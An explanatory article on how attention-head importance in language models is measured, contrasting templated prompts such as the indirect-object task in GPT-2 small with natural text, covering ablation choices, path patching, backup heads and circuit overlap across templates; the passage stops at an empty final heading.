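# Attention head importance on templated prompts and on natural text

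## What it means to score a head on a set of text

Attention head importance measures how much an attention head affects what a language model predicts. An attention head is a small part of the model that carries information from earlier words in a text to later ones. Even GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that researchers still use as a test bed, has 144 of them. To score a head, researchers remove or alter it, run the model on some text and record how far the output changes. The text often consists of hundreds of sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", all built from one template. The model should complete this one with "Mary". If the model does badly without the head, researchers tend to describe the head by its role in that task.

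The same head also runs on everything else the model processes. In *HeadVis*, a paper from the AI company Anthropic on a tool for inspecting heads, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) concluded that a head's behaviour across the full range of text rarely matches what a narrow task suggests. That is a strong claim to base on a modest number of case studies, and judging it requires knowing what a score on a set of text measures.

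### What a head reads and writes

A transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, takes in text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. It turns each token into a vector (a long list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running vector at each position the residual stream. Each layer reads from the stream and adds its output to it, so the stream is always the original token vector plus the outputs of the layers so far. A typical layer has several attention heads, which are the only parts that move information between positions, followed by a block called an MLP, which works on each position separately.

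A head's weights split into two parts. The QK circuit settles where the head reads. The head computes a query vector at the current position and a key vector at every position up to and including it. The match between query and key gives a score, and a softmax (exponentiate, then divide by the total) turns the scores into attention weights that sum to one. The OV circuit settles what the head writes once it attends somewhere. Let xⱼ be the stream at position j, and Aᵢⱼ the attention weight from position i to position j. What the head adds to the stream at position i is then

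output at i = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ · W_OV · xⱼ

where W_OV is a matrix that stays the same for every text. In the sentence about Mary and John, a head could attend from the final "to" back to "Mary", which is the QK part, and add a vector at "to" that makes "Mary" a likelier next word, which is the OV part. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, found heads in GPT-2 small that do this, within a circuit of 26 heads for the task, which they named indirect object identification (IOI).

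After the last layer, the model multiplies the stream by one more matrix to get a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. Another softmax turns the logits into probabilities. The loss at a position is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, measured in nats. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69 nats, and a probability of one in a hundred gives 4.6. When the loss rises by 2 nats, the probability of the right token falls to about a seventh of its earlier value.

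The vectors are hard to read. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild a model's activation vectors, each from a few features out of a very large set. Each feature is a direction in the model's activations, and many have a readable meaning. Luger and colleagues use features from a close relative of this method to explain why heads attend where they do. One head attended from "gleam" to the line break after "dream" because the QK circuit matched a feature for an "-ea" sound at the end of a line with a feature for a line break after an "ee" sound.

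### The four inputs of a score

A head has no importance as such. A score depends on the head, the set of text, the output measure, and whatever takes the place of the head's output. With loss as the measure, the definition is

importance = average over the text of (loss with the head replaced − loss with the head intact)

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) defines the importance of a model component, such as an attention head, as the gap in performance between the full model and the same model with that component disabled, measured on inputs that a person has chosen to represent some behaviour.

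Two scores for a head can easily differ in several inputs. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026), for example, reports two scores for the heads it selects, and only the heads are the same in both.

| Input | Few-shot score | Web-text score |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | the selected heads | the selected heads |
| Text | prompts from nineteen tasks, each with ten worked examples | 10,000 documents from FineWeb-Edu, a corpus of educational web pages |
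| Output measure | F1, the overlap between the model's answer and the right one | loss on each token |
| Replacement | the head's average output at the last token, over 29 tasks | the head's average output on natural text, at all positions |

Both scores are sensible. But if a group of heads ranks high on one and low on the other, the difference may come from the text, the measure, or the replacement, and we can't tell which from the two scores alone.

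Papers usually refer to the text a head is scored on by the name of its task, which makes the text itself easy to overlook. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026) points out that nobody specifies such a task formally. In practice the task is a dataset, and researchers average over its examples as though the model handled them all the same way.

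Removing a head's output means replacing it with something else. Zero ablation replaces it with zeros. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) traces this practice to 2019 work by Michel and colleagues, who tested the 144 heads of the language model BERT this way and found that most contributed little. Mean ablation uses the head's average output over some reference text, and resample ablation uses its output on another, randomly chosen text.

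*Thinking Sparks!* (2025) makes the difference between zero and mean ablation exact by splitting a head's output into its average and its deviation from that average on the current text. Zero ablation removes both, while mean ablation removes only the deviation. Wang and colleagues prefer mean ablation because zero is an arbitrary value and later layers may rely on the average as a constant. *Thinking Sparks!* still uses zero ablation because the mean ablations it tried barely distinguished one group of heads from another. It treats a large effect only as evidence that the model needs the heads when nothing replaces their output.

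The choice of replacement affects both the scores of components and their ranking. Li and Janson argue that a replacement removes the head's information about the text and may also insert misleading content that disrupts later layers. To isolate the effect of the removal, they searched for the constant replacement that hurts the model least. On the IOI task, for the median component among heads and MLP blocks, this constant did 11 per cent of the damage of zero ablation, 18 per cent of that of resampling and 33 per cent of that of mean ablation. They attribute the rest of the damage in each case to the substitute. Mean ablation's ranking of components had a rank correlation of 0.83 with a ranking that took its replacements from matched comparison prompts, while the correlation for zero ablation was 0.59.

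A head can affect the prediction directly or through later heads and MLPs. To measure the total effect, which includes both routes, researchers replace the head's output and let every later layer recompute. *Successor Heads* (2023) describes measuring the direct effect by subtracting the head's original output at the end of the model and adding the replacement there, so that no later layer responds to the change.

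A head's total effect can differ widely from its direct effect. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) studied Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind, on multiple-choice questions and found one head in layer 24 whose large total effect came mostly through later heads that use its output. The total effect can also understate a head's contribution, because later components sometimes compensate when the head is removed (self-repair). *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) uses a measure between the direct and total effects, zeroing a head while holding all attention patterns at their values from the intact run. Later heads then attend to the same positions as before, but the information they copy from those positions can change.

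On templated prompts, the output is usually measured by the logit difference, which is the score for the right token minus the score for a specific wrong one. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small's average logit difference on IOI sentences is 3.56, which makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John". The model scored the right name higher in 99.3 per cent of cases, but gave it an average probability of only 49 per cent, because much of the rest went to words other than the two names. Loss takes those other words into account, while logit difference compares only the two names. A head that only makes names in general more probable can therefore affect the loss without changing the logit difference.

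KL divergence compares the whole distribution of next-token probabilities with and without the head. It is zero when nothing has changed, and it counts both improvements and damage. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, a guide to overwriting parts of one model run with values from another, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) advise computing several measures, and they trust the logit difference most when the measures disagree. The choice of measure can determine whether a head is detected at all. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) found both of the heads that push against the right name when they used logit difference on IOI prompts, but only one when they used probability on the same prompts.

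### Templated prompts and natural text

Templated prompts are made by filling slots in a few fixed sentence frames. Wang and colleagues filled 15 frames for IOI with random names, places and objects. Natural text is drawn from a broad corpus. Most of what people write to language models is unlike an IOI sentence about who gave a drink to whom, so the popularity of templates needs explaining.

A template supplies one known right answer and one plausible wrong answer, which the logit difference requires. Wang and colleagues used only single-token names, so one prediction is enough to score each prompt. A template also makes it easy to build a comparison prompt that removes only the information the task needs. Their comparison prompt replaces "Mary", "John" and "John" with three unrelated names, so it stays grammatical but no name is the obvious completion. If replacing a head's output in the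 original run with its output from this prompt sharply reduces the logit difference, the head was carrying information about which name is which.

Such a test is precise, but it does not detect whatever the two prompts share. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of swapping "Angela Merkel is the leader of" for "Joe Biden is the leader of". The swap reveals components that distinguish the two politicians but misses any component that makes the answer a country.

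Templates also line up token positions across examples. Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, discuss prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17", where every example has the same number of tokens and each position plays the same role. Researchers can then average a head's effect at the starting year separately from its effect at the last token. The paper notes that realistic datasets are "not nearly this templatic". Without alignment, researchers often sum a head's effects over positions, so a helpful effect at one position can cancel a harmful one at another.

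Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) introduce *CircuitKIT*, a software library for finding circuits, and say that circuit research has largely stayed on a standard set of tasks because well-formed prompt pairs take so much work to construct. Eleven of the library's thirteen search methods need such pairs. Before a search, the library can check that a dataset has equal token counts and single-token answers, and that the model already gets enough of the questions right. Ordinary web text would fail most of these checks.

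On natural text, researchers score the model's prediction at every token, have no designated wrong answer to compare against, and usually replace the head's output with a mean or a resampled value. In *Copy Suppression*, for example, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) scored a head of GPT-2 small by loss and KL divergence on OpenWebText, an open imitation of that model's training data. The resulting average weights each situation by how often it occurs, which no template does, but it also combines everything the head does into one number.

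### Frequency and the difference between "essential" and "mainly"

Heimersheim and Nanda state the limit of a templated result flatly: it says nothing about the model outside the prompts used. How much this leaves open is a matter of arithmetic. Take some pattern that fills a fraction f of all token positions in a corpus. Then

overall effect = f × (effect on the pattern) + (1 − f) × (average effect everywhere else)

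Suppose a head reduces the model's loss by 2 nats wherever a certain pattern occurs and by an average of 0.001 nats at all other positions. If the pattern occurs at 1 in 10,000 positions, it contributes 0.0001 × 2 = 0.0002 nats to the head's overall effect, and the other positions contribute 0.9999 × 0.001 ≈ 0.001 nats. The overall effect is about 0.0012 nats, and about 83 per cent of it comes from outside the pattern.

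Testing this head on the pattern alone would correctly show that it is essential there, since the right token becomes seven times less probable without it. Whether the head is *mainly for* the pattern depends on the pattern's share of its overall effect, which here is 17 per cent. For the pattern to account for half, it would have to fill about 1 in 2,000 positions, or the head would have to save 10 nats on it instead of 2. A head can also be entirely for a pattern without being essential to it, as when it saves only 0.01 nats on that pattern and nothing anywhere else.

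In a templated experiment, every scored position is an instance of the pattern, so f is 1 and the second term of the formula is zero. The experiment can show that a head is "essential for the task" under the chosen replacement and measure. Showing that the head is "mainly for the task" also requires the pattern's frequency and the head's effect on the rest of the text, which more prompts from the same template can't provide.

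Real measurements show the same trade-off between effect size and frequency. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) removed the position information that a cluster of heads writes and sorted the change in loss by the kind of token the model had to predict. Loss rose most on tokens inside numbers, by 0.028 nats, 2.6 times the average. It rose by 0.016 nats on tokens that begin a word, but ordinary prose has far more words than numbers, so word beginnings probably account for more of the total. On tokens that continue a word, loss fell by 0.006 nats. Decreases like this make percentage shares unreliable, because they cancel increases in the sum, and they are one reason to report KL divergence alongside loss.

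The small term in the invented example, 0.001 nats at each of the other positions, might reflect many minor functions of the head. It might also reflect slight, general damage from a poor replacement, of the kind Li and Janson describe, which adds up because those positions make up nearly the whole corpus. One check is to repeat the measurement with a different replacement. *Successor Heads* did this for its loss results, which hardly changed when it used resampling instead of the mean.

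## The indirect-object heads in GPT-2 small

Wang and colleagues gave heads in the IOI circuit names such as "name mover" and "S-inhibition head", based on what the heads do in one small family of sentences. Researchers still use those names years later. How far the names can be trusted depends on how small that family is and on which names the team checked on any other text.

### The sentences and the comparison set

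Every IOI sentence introduces two people and then names one of them again. The person named twice is the subject, and the other is the indirect object, which is the right answer. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the subject is John and the right answer is Mary. In the head names, S stands for the subject, S1 for his first mention and S2 for his second.

The 15 templates are similar. Thirteen end with one person giving the other something, and two end with one person speaking to the other after an argument. All put "and" between the two names. Each template comes in two orders, with the subject second in the pair, as above (ABBA), or first (BABA). The names come from a list of 100 English first names, and the places and objects come from a hand-made list of 20 common words. The baseline for the experiments is the model's average logit difference on these sentences,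 which is 3.56.

Wang and colleagues computed the averages for mean ablation from the comparison set, where each sentence has three unrelated names. Averages over the IOI sentences would still carry the information that a name has occurred twice, which the task depends on. They also averaged within each template separately, because a position that holds a verb in one template may hold a name in another.

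Template averages still contain the information that a name should come next, so the experiments can explain why the model predicts "Mary" over "John", but not why it predicts a name at all. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) recommends zero ablation if the circuit should also include the mechanism for predicting a name.

### Path patching

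To find the heads, Wang and colleagues needed to separate a head's own effect on some later point from effects that pass through other heads. Their method, path patching, takes four runs of the model:

1. Run the comparison sentence and save every head's output.
2. Run the original sentence and save every head's output.
3. Run the original again with the tested head set to its comparison value and all other heads frozen at their original values. MLPs recompute. Save what arrives at a chosen receiver, which is either the end of the residual stream or the query, key or value input of a later head.
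4. Run the original once more, give the receiver the saved value, and let everything after it recompute. The change in logit difference measures how much the path matters.

The third run freezes the other heads, which blocks every path through them but leaves paths through MLPs open. "Direct" therefore has a slightly broader meaning here than in the direct-effect measure described earlier, where no later layer responds to the change.

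The search began at the output, with the end of the residual stream as the receiver. Only a few late heads had large effects. Patching 9.6, 9.9 or 10.0 sharply lowered the logit difference, and patching 10.7 or 11.10 raised it. The next step used the queries of 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 as the receiver and identified four earlier heads, and the search continued backwards from there. Every step used IOI sentences, so a head could enter the circuit only by affecting the choice between the two names.

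### One sentence through the circuit

The heads act in the reverse of the order in which they were discovered. In the earlier sentence about Mary and John, two previous-token heads write information about the first "John" at the next token, "went".

At the second "John", duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John". Induction heads attend to "went", because the information stored there matches the current token. Both groups write information at the second "John" that depends on the first one's position.

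At the final "to", the four S-inhibition heads attend mainly to the second "John", with an average attention of 0.51, and copy information from it to the final position. This information changes the queries of the three name movers, which work at the same position, so that they attend less to the first "John". The name movers put an average attention of 0.59 on "Mary", and their output raises its score. Two negative name movers also attend to names but lower the score of the name they attend to. One of them, head 10.7, has since become one of the most closely studied heads in the model.

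Wang and colleagues then asked what the S-inhibition heads pass on. They took these heads' outputs from altered sentences and inserted them into the original run. Random names in unchanged positions reduced the logit difference from 3.55 to 2.45. With the original subject name but the first two names swapped, it fell to −0.99, and with both kinds of information reversed it fell to −3.16. A simple sum fits all six combinations they tried, with an average error of 7 per cent of the baseline:

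logit difference ≈ 2.31 × position + 0.99 × name

Here "position" is 1 when the position information is intact and −1 when it is reversed. "Name" takes the same values, or 0 for a random name. The position of the first "John" has more than twice the effect of the name itself.

The known function of induction heads is to continue a repeated pattern, so at the second "John" they should make "went" more likely. The circuit instead uses their output as a pointer to the first "John". Patching the duplicate-token and induction heads from sentences with altered positions produced at least 88 per cent of the drop that came from patching the S-inhibition heads. Patching from sentences with different names in the same positions produced less than 8 per cent. Wang and colleagues did not work out how the pointer arises, and they warn that a component's main function does not always fully describe what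 it does. Head 5.5 would look like a head for marking positions if it were tested only on IOI sentences, and tests of induction alone would miss that use.

The information in the position signal may partly reflect the templates. Wang and colleagues expected it to be mostly the distance between the subject's two mentions, since longer openings left the logit difference unchanged. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) used sparse autoencoder features to examine the signal and found that, on ABBA prompts, the S-inhibition heads move a feature that roughly means "a duplicate that follows 'and'". This feature steers the name movers away from the name after "and". Such a signal works on all 15 templates because they all join the names with "and". These prompts can't show what happens when a text introduces its two people in separate sentences.

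### What each label rests on

The table lists the seven classes and every check that goes beyond the effect on IOI sentences.

| Class | Heads | Role on the templates | Check outside the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | mark the token after the first "John" | attention on random tokens |
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 3.0, 0.10 | attend from the second "John" to the first | attention on random repeats (0.1, 3.0); a look at web text (0.10) |
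| Induction | 5.5, 6.9, 5.8, 5.9 | attend from the second "John" to the token after the first | attention and copying on random repeats (5.5, 6.9) |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | turn the name movers away from "John" | none |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | copy "Mary" to the output | copy score; output on random repeats |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | push "Mary" down | copy score with reversed sign; output on random repeats |
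| Backup name mover | 9.0 and 9.7; 10.1, 10.2, 10.6 and 10.10; 11.2 and 11.9 | take over when the name movers are gone | output on random repeats |

Across 500 IOI sentences, the more a name mover attended to a name, the further it pushed the output towards that name (correlation above 0.81). Wang and colleagues then used a copy score to test the OV circuit by itself. They took the residual stream at a name after the first MLP, multiplied it by the head's OV matrix as though the head attended only to that name, and converted the result into scores over the vocabulary. The copy score is the share of 1,000 samples in which the name was among the top five tokens. All three name movers scored above 95 per cent, compared with under 20 per cent for an average head. With the sign of the OV matrix reversed, the negative name movers scored 98 per cent, compared with 12 per cent for an average head.

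The score is good evidence that these heads copy names when they attend to them. But it is calculated as if the heads were already attending to the names, so it can't show when they do so in other text. It also tests only names, so a head that copied every kind of token would score just as well, and "name mover" would be too narrow a label for it.

Wang and colleagues tested their labels for the earlier heads on sequences unrelated to IOI. They drew 100 random tokens from the vocabulary, repeated the sequence once, and measured where each head attended. Heads 0.1 and 3.0 were among the three that attended most to the earlier copy of the current token. Heads 5.5 and 6.9 were among the five that attended most to the token after that copy, and among the 20 that contributed most to predicting the next token. The two previous-token heads ranked first and second for attending one token back. Most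 of the name movers and backups also pushed towards the correct next token on these sequences, while the negative heads pushed against it. The researchers took this as a sign that these heads contribute to predictions beyond IOI.

The paper examines ordinary text only for head 0.10, which failed the random-token test for duplicate heads. The researchers inspected this head's attention on OpenWebText by eye and give no figures. The head mostly attended to the current token, but if that token was a name that had already appeared, the head attended to the earlier mention.

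Wang and colleagues did not remove any of the 26 heads on web text or measure loss or average attention there, though other researchers have since tested several of these heads on web text. They also did not count how often sentences like the IOI prompts occur in a corpus, and without that frequency we cannot conclude that a head essential for IOI is mainly for IOI. They did not test the S-inhibition heads outside the task, and they say they do not understand those heads' attention patterns. For lack of time, they did not check whether the weights of the duplicate-token heads really detect matching tokens.

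### The 87 per cent

To test the circuit as a whole, Wang and colleagues kept the outputs of its 26 heads at the token positions where they are thought to act and replaced all other attention-head outputs with template averages. The logit difference fell by 0.46, to 87 per cent of its original value. They left the MLPs intact, although the task also depends on them. Removing either the first MLP alone or all the others together reverses the model's preference between the two names.

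A circuit half the size matched the full model more closely, with a logit difference within 0.1 of the model's. It left out the backup heads, the negative heads and the three heads with more diffuse attention (0.10, 5.8 and 5.9). Heads with opposite effects can cancel out, so a close match on the average does not show that the circuit contains the right heads. The researchers therefore also compared each circuit with the full model after removing the same heads from both. The larger circuit did better than the smaller one when they chose those heads at random or by class. But when they searched for the most damaging choices, the larger circuit and the full model differed by up to 3.09, nearly as much as the intact model's logit difference. Components outside the larger circuit's 26 heads can evidently produce much of the model's preference for the right name.

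The 87 per cent figure also depends heavily on the method of measurement. When Miller and colleagues cut individual connections between components instead of replacing whole outputs, the median score rose well above 100 per cent, meaning that the circuit gave the right name a larger advantage over the wrong one than the full model does. Resampling gave lower scores than averaging, and replacing outputs at every token position also lowered the scores. BABA sentences scored higher than ABBA ones. Calculating a percentage for each sentence and then averaging the percentages gave a higher score than dividing the circuit's average by the full model's.

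Under one fixed method, the middle half of the scores for individual sentences spanned up to 50 percentage points. A few outliers reached tens of thousands of per cent, presumably because the model's own logit difference was close to zero on those sentences. The circuit reproduces the model's average behaviour on the templates well, but not its behaviour on many individual sentences.

### The backup name movers

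When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5 per cent, even though these heads have the largest direct effect in favour of the right name. They ran path patching again on the damaged model and found that other heads had taken over. They classed eight of these as backup name movers because each had a direct effect above 2 per cent after the removal and did not belong to another class. They call this cut-off arbitrary.

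Later experiments measured this takeover. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) found that removing the three name movers lowered the logit difference on their prompts by 0.28, from a baseline of 2.57. When the backups were removed as well, the combined effect was 1.9 times the sum of the separate effects. On a single template, *Mechanistic Tomography* (2026) measured a loss of 0.463 from removing the name movers, 0.350 from removing the backups and 1.869 from removing both. The loss from removing the backups therefore rose from 0.350 with the name movers in place to 1.406 without them.

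Backup heads account for only part of the model's compensation when the name movers are removed. Over four sentence frames in both name orders, *Mechanistic Tomography* found that the two negative heads reduced the model's score by 2.270 when the model was intact, but by only 0.440 after the name movers were removed. The negative heads have less to suppress because the residual stream contains less of "Mary". This drop in suppression is larger than the backups' gain. McDougall and colleagues describe how, after the removal, backup heads attend more to the right name and copy more of it, while negative heads attend less to it and suppress it less.

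A head's importance therefore depends on the state of the other heads as well as on the text. The name movers have the largest direct effects of any heads on the indirect-object task, but a removal test would make them look almost unnecessary for it.

Wang and colleagues guessed that the takeover comes from dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training so that it learns to cope without them. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar compensation between layers in models trained without dropout, so dropout isn't necessary for compensation, though it may still contribute in GPT-2. The effect also occurs outside templates. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single heads on the full training distribution and found self-repair in several model families, though it was incomplete and varied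 widely from prompt to prompt.

Wang and colleagues offer another explanation for the duplication in a footnote. They argue that training is unlikely to produce perfectly redundant parts, but that parts are more likely to seem redundant when one studies only a slice of the training data. Two heads that both copy "Mary" here may do different things on other text, and 15 templates would not reveal the difference.

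The eight backup heads differ even on IOI sentences. Four behave like name movers, and two attend equally to both names and copy both. Head 11.2 favours the subject, which is the wrong answer, and 9.7 attends to the subject's second mention. The heads are grouped as backups because of what they have in common after one particular intervention. They probably have regular functions on other text, since it would be surprising if eight heads in GPT-2 small served only as backups for this task.

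The word "backup" also suggests a part that sits idle until something breaks. Gong and colleagues describe the backup heads as dormant in this sense, but Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) dispute this in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*. They weakened and then reversed the signal from name movers 9.6 and 9.9 in steps, instead of deleting it. A head that switches on should stay flat at first and then jump, whereas a head that always responds to the name movers should change in proportion to their signal. Seven of the ten later heads they tested responded linearly, and all seven helped the correct name more as the name movers' signal fell. On this reading, these heads already oppose the name movers in the intact model, and removing the name movers only ends that opposition.

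The earlier data fit this fairly well. Wang and colleagues noted that the heads that contributed most to the correct name after the removal had already contributed slightly before it. But ten heads in one model on one task are a small sample, and Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't rule out a component that does nothing until another fails.

### Sentences with both names repeated

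Wang and colleagues summarise the circuit as three steps: find the names, drop any that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. If both names occur twice, these steps leave no name to output. They built such sentences by adding a remark like "Mary had a good day" after introducing the two names and before describing the gift.

The model now preferred the wrong name 23 per cent of the time, up from 0.7 per cent, and the average logit difference fell to 1.23. When the extra sentence was about John instead, the model preferred the wrong name in only 0.4 per cent of cases, so adding a sentence did not by itself cause the errors. The results matched what the researchers had predicted from the circuit, although they concede that someone could have thought of these sentences without it.

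The other 77 per cent are harder to explain. The three-step procedure does not explain why the model usually still prefers "Mary" when both names are repeated. Wang and colleagues saw the S-inhibition heads attend to the second "Mary" as well as the second "John". Neither the IOI sentences nor the comparison set repeats both names, so they left this case out of their analysis. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) later found that head 8.6 attends about equally to the two repeated names in the full model but clearly favours the subject when the circuit runs alone. Stories and news reports usually mention people more than once, so sentences that repeat both names are probably more common in natural text than sentences like those in the templates.

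## How head importance changes with the template and the comparison prompt

The sentences in which Wang and colleagues repeated both names stayed close to the original IOI templates. Subject-verb agreement allows a harder test of whether a circuit still describes the model when the prompts change, because the same problem occurs in very different sentences. A model should prefer "are" to "is" after "The keys", "The keys to the cabinet" and "The keys that the guard lost".

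Studies from 2026 seem to disagree about how much of the mechanism stays the same when the template or comparison prompt changes, partly because they measured different things.

### Agreement circuits with few connections in common

Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, gave GPT-2 small 1,000 agreement prompts built from many templates and found a separate circuit for each prompt. Each circuit is a set of edges, which carry the output of one component, such as a head or an MLP, to the input of a later one. GPT-2 small has about 30,000 edges.

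Each prompt has a comparison prompt that calls for the other verb form, such as "The books on the table" for "The book on the table". To score the edges, Wu and colleagues turned the token vectors of the comparison prompt into those of the original in 200 small steps:

edge score = Σₖ (sensitivity of the output at step k) × (change in what the edge carries from step k to k + 1)

The output here is the total probability of verbs with the right grammatical number minus that of verbs with the wrong one. The edges with the largest scores, positive or negative, form the circuit. Wu and colleagues chose a circuit size at which the circuits reproduced the effect of switching prompts with an average error below 20 per cent.

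Wu and colleagues compared circuits with the Jaccard index, the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in either. It is 1 for identical circuits and 0 for circuits that share no edges. The templates fell into two groups. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group but almost not at all between groups. The template also affected the circuits found in the open model Pythia-160M and those found for IOI prompts. Wu and colleagues conclude that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable, since nobody can list every template.

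The index makes partial overlap look small. For one pair of prompts with circuits of 712 and 754 edges, the index was 0.126. This means the circuits shared 164 edges, more than a fifth of each, whereas two random sets of these sizes would share about 18.

Wu and colleagues also ran each prompt in this pair with the other's circuit. On "The senators like to watch television shows and", the full model favoured verbs of the right number by 0.353 in probability, and the borrowed circuit still favoured them by 0.257. On "The teachers the parent", the start of a phrase like "The teachers the parent likes", the full model's margin was 0.120, but the borrowed circuit's was −0.224, so it favoured the wrong verbs. Low overlap therefore sometimes comes with a real difference in function, though we can't tell from one pair how common such reversals are.

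The grammar of these two prompts may explain the difference. The verb agrees with "senators", several words back, in the first prompt and with "parent", the last word, in the second. Some head therefore has to move the grammatical number of "senators" to the end of the first prompt, while in the second the number is already there. Of the 15 pairs of templates in the study, nine put the relevant noun earlier in the prompt and six put it last. The noun's position could be what separates the two groups, although Wu and colleagues attribute the difference to templates in general.

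### Different edges, same function

Low overlap can also arise when the computation has not changed. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) kept the prompt layout fixed and varied only how common the words were. Each prompt had five random words, a target word, ten other words, and then the first five again, after which the model should predict the target. They tested four bands of word frequency and a mixture on five Pythia models, from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Three searches for each combination of model and word frequency condition gave 75 circuits.

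In the largest model, circuits from different word-frequency bands had an average Jaccard index of 0.37. Circuits from repeated searches within one band, with freshly drawn words, reached only 0.39. Nearly all of the variation therefore came from the search, which selects among many interchangeable connections, and the low overlap between bands is little evidence that the model copies rare and common words in different ways.

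Bayat Makou and colleagues then tested what the edges do by starting with those that appeared in all five conditions and adding those that appeared in only one. This raised accuracy on the other conditions by 81 to 97 per cent as much as on the condition the added edges came from, depending on the model. In the four larger models, the edges present in at least three conditions closed at least 99 per cent of the accuracy gap between the edges common to all five and the full circuit.

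Previous-token heads were strongly over-represented in the common part in every model. Heads with the standard induction attention pattern were also strongly over-represented there in every model above 70 million parameters, and in the largest model all 25 of them were in the common part. Heads that mostly attend to the start of the text were under-represented.

To check that the transfer test could detect different functions, the researchers also trained small transformers on a task with two rules. Given one cue, the model had to copy from the prompt, and given another, it had to answer from a memorised table. In the six models where separate ablations confirmed that the rules used different components, circuits for the same rule had an index of 0.79 and circuits for different rules had an index of 0.21. Edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other.

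A smaller agreement experiment used one sentence frame and varied the frequency of the nouns. Across the five models, the overlap in important heads between frequency bands was 0.54 to 0.84, close to the 0.59 to 0.91 for repeated searches within a band. This is compatible with the results of Wu and colleagues, who changed both the frame and the words.

Edge overlap can also understate how much two circuits depend on the same heads. If a head sends its output to different later components in each circuit, the circuits share the head but none of those edges. In the largest Pythia model, the edges common to all five conditions reached an accuracy of only about 0.12 on the copying task. When Bayat Makou and colleagues restored every other outgoing edge of the same components, accuracy rose by 0.85, so the common components were nearly enough for the task.

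### One agreement head across templates

*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026) directly tested function across templates. The researchers looked for an agreement circuit in Pythia-1b using sentences such as "The guard near the doctors". The circuit they found consists of head 13.7 and 18 individual MLP neurons. Ten of the neurons act at the subject and respond mainly to plural nouns. The head carries the subject's grammatical number to the final position, where the other eight neurons raise or lower the scores of particular verb forms.

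They report two percentages, necessity and sufficiency. Necessity is the share of the model's preference for the right verb that disappears under mean ablation. To measure sufficiency, they replace the circuit's activations with those from the same sentence with the subject's number changed, such as "The guards near the doctors". A score of 100 per cent means that the replacement shifts the preference as much as changing the subject itself would. Head 13.7 alone scored 67 per cent on necessity and 68 per cent on sufficiency. The table gives the scores for the whole circuit.

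| Type of sentence | Example | Necessity | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original template | The guard near the doctors | 78% | 83% |
| Subject relative clause | The guard that liked the doctor | 86% | 89% |
| Object relative clause | The guard that the doctor liked | 76% | 80% |
| Subject only | The guard | 67% | 78% |
| Original plus adverb | The guard near the doctors often | not given | 42% |
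| WikiText (Wikipedia articles) | The walls of the nave | 73% | 82% |

The circuit carries over well, with two exceptions. The larger is the adverb, with which the model still slightly favoured the verb for the original subject after the swap. An added adjective or a longer phrase before the verb hardly mattered. Yao and colleagues suggest that the late neurons may be specific to predictions right after a noun phrase.

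The subject-only template looks only slightly worse in the table, but it stood out when the researchers moved activations between templates. Activations from "The guard" had a sufficiency of only 53 to 59 per cent in the three longer templates, while activations from the longer templates reached 85 to 93 per cent in the subject-only template. This asymmetry would make sense if the head carries a weaker signal when the subject is already the last word. The templates of Wu and colleagues may also differ in whether the subject's number has to be carried to a later word.

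For the WikiText result, Yao and colleagues selected 80 sentences for agreement, wrote a counterpart to each with the other grammatical number, and changed past-tense verbs to the present. Nearly all the sentences have a noun followed by a prepositional phrase, like the template used to find the circuit. The result shows that the head works with real vocabulary and longer phrases, but not what else it does in ordinary text or how much of its overall effect comes from agreement.

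Most of the apparent conflict between these studies probably comes from counting edges and from the range of grammar in the templates. Wu and colleagues included six pairs of templates in which no head has to move the number, while Yao and colleagues had only one such template, the weak donor. The reversed preference after "The teachers the parent" is still evidence that changing the template can change the computation.

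Head importance also depends on the model. Yao and colleagues examined ten Pythia-410m models from separate training runs. The most important agreement head was in a layer between 16 and 23, depending on the model, and its score, the lower of necessity and sufficiency, ranged from 32 to 88 per cent. If a model spreads agreement over many heads, the important heads can differ more between templates. Overlap between templates can also be well above zero. In a small model of Python code, Wu and colleagues measured an average overlap index of 0.37 between templates for closing a quotation and 0.39 between templates for continuing after "else" or "elif". To separate the effects of model and template, researchers would need to run the transfer test on all the agreement templates in one model, with repeated searches as a baseline.

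### What the comparison prompt leaves out

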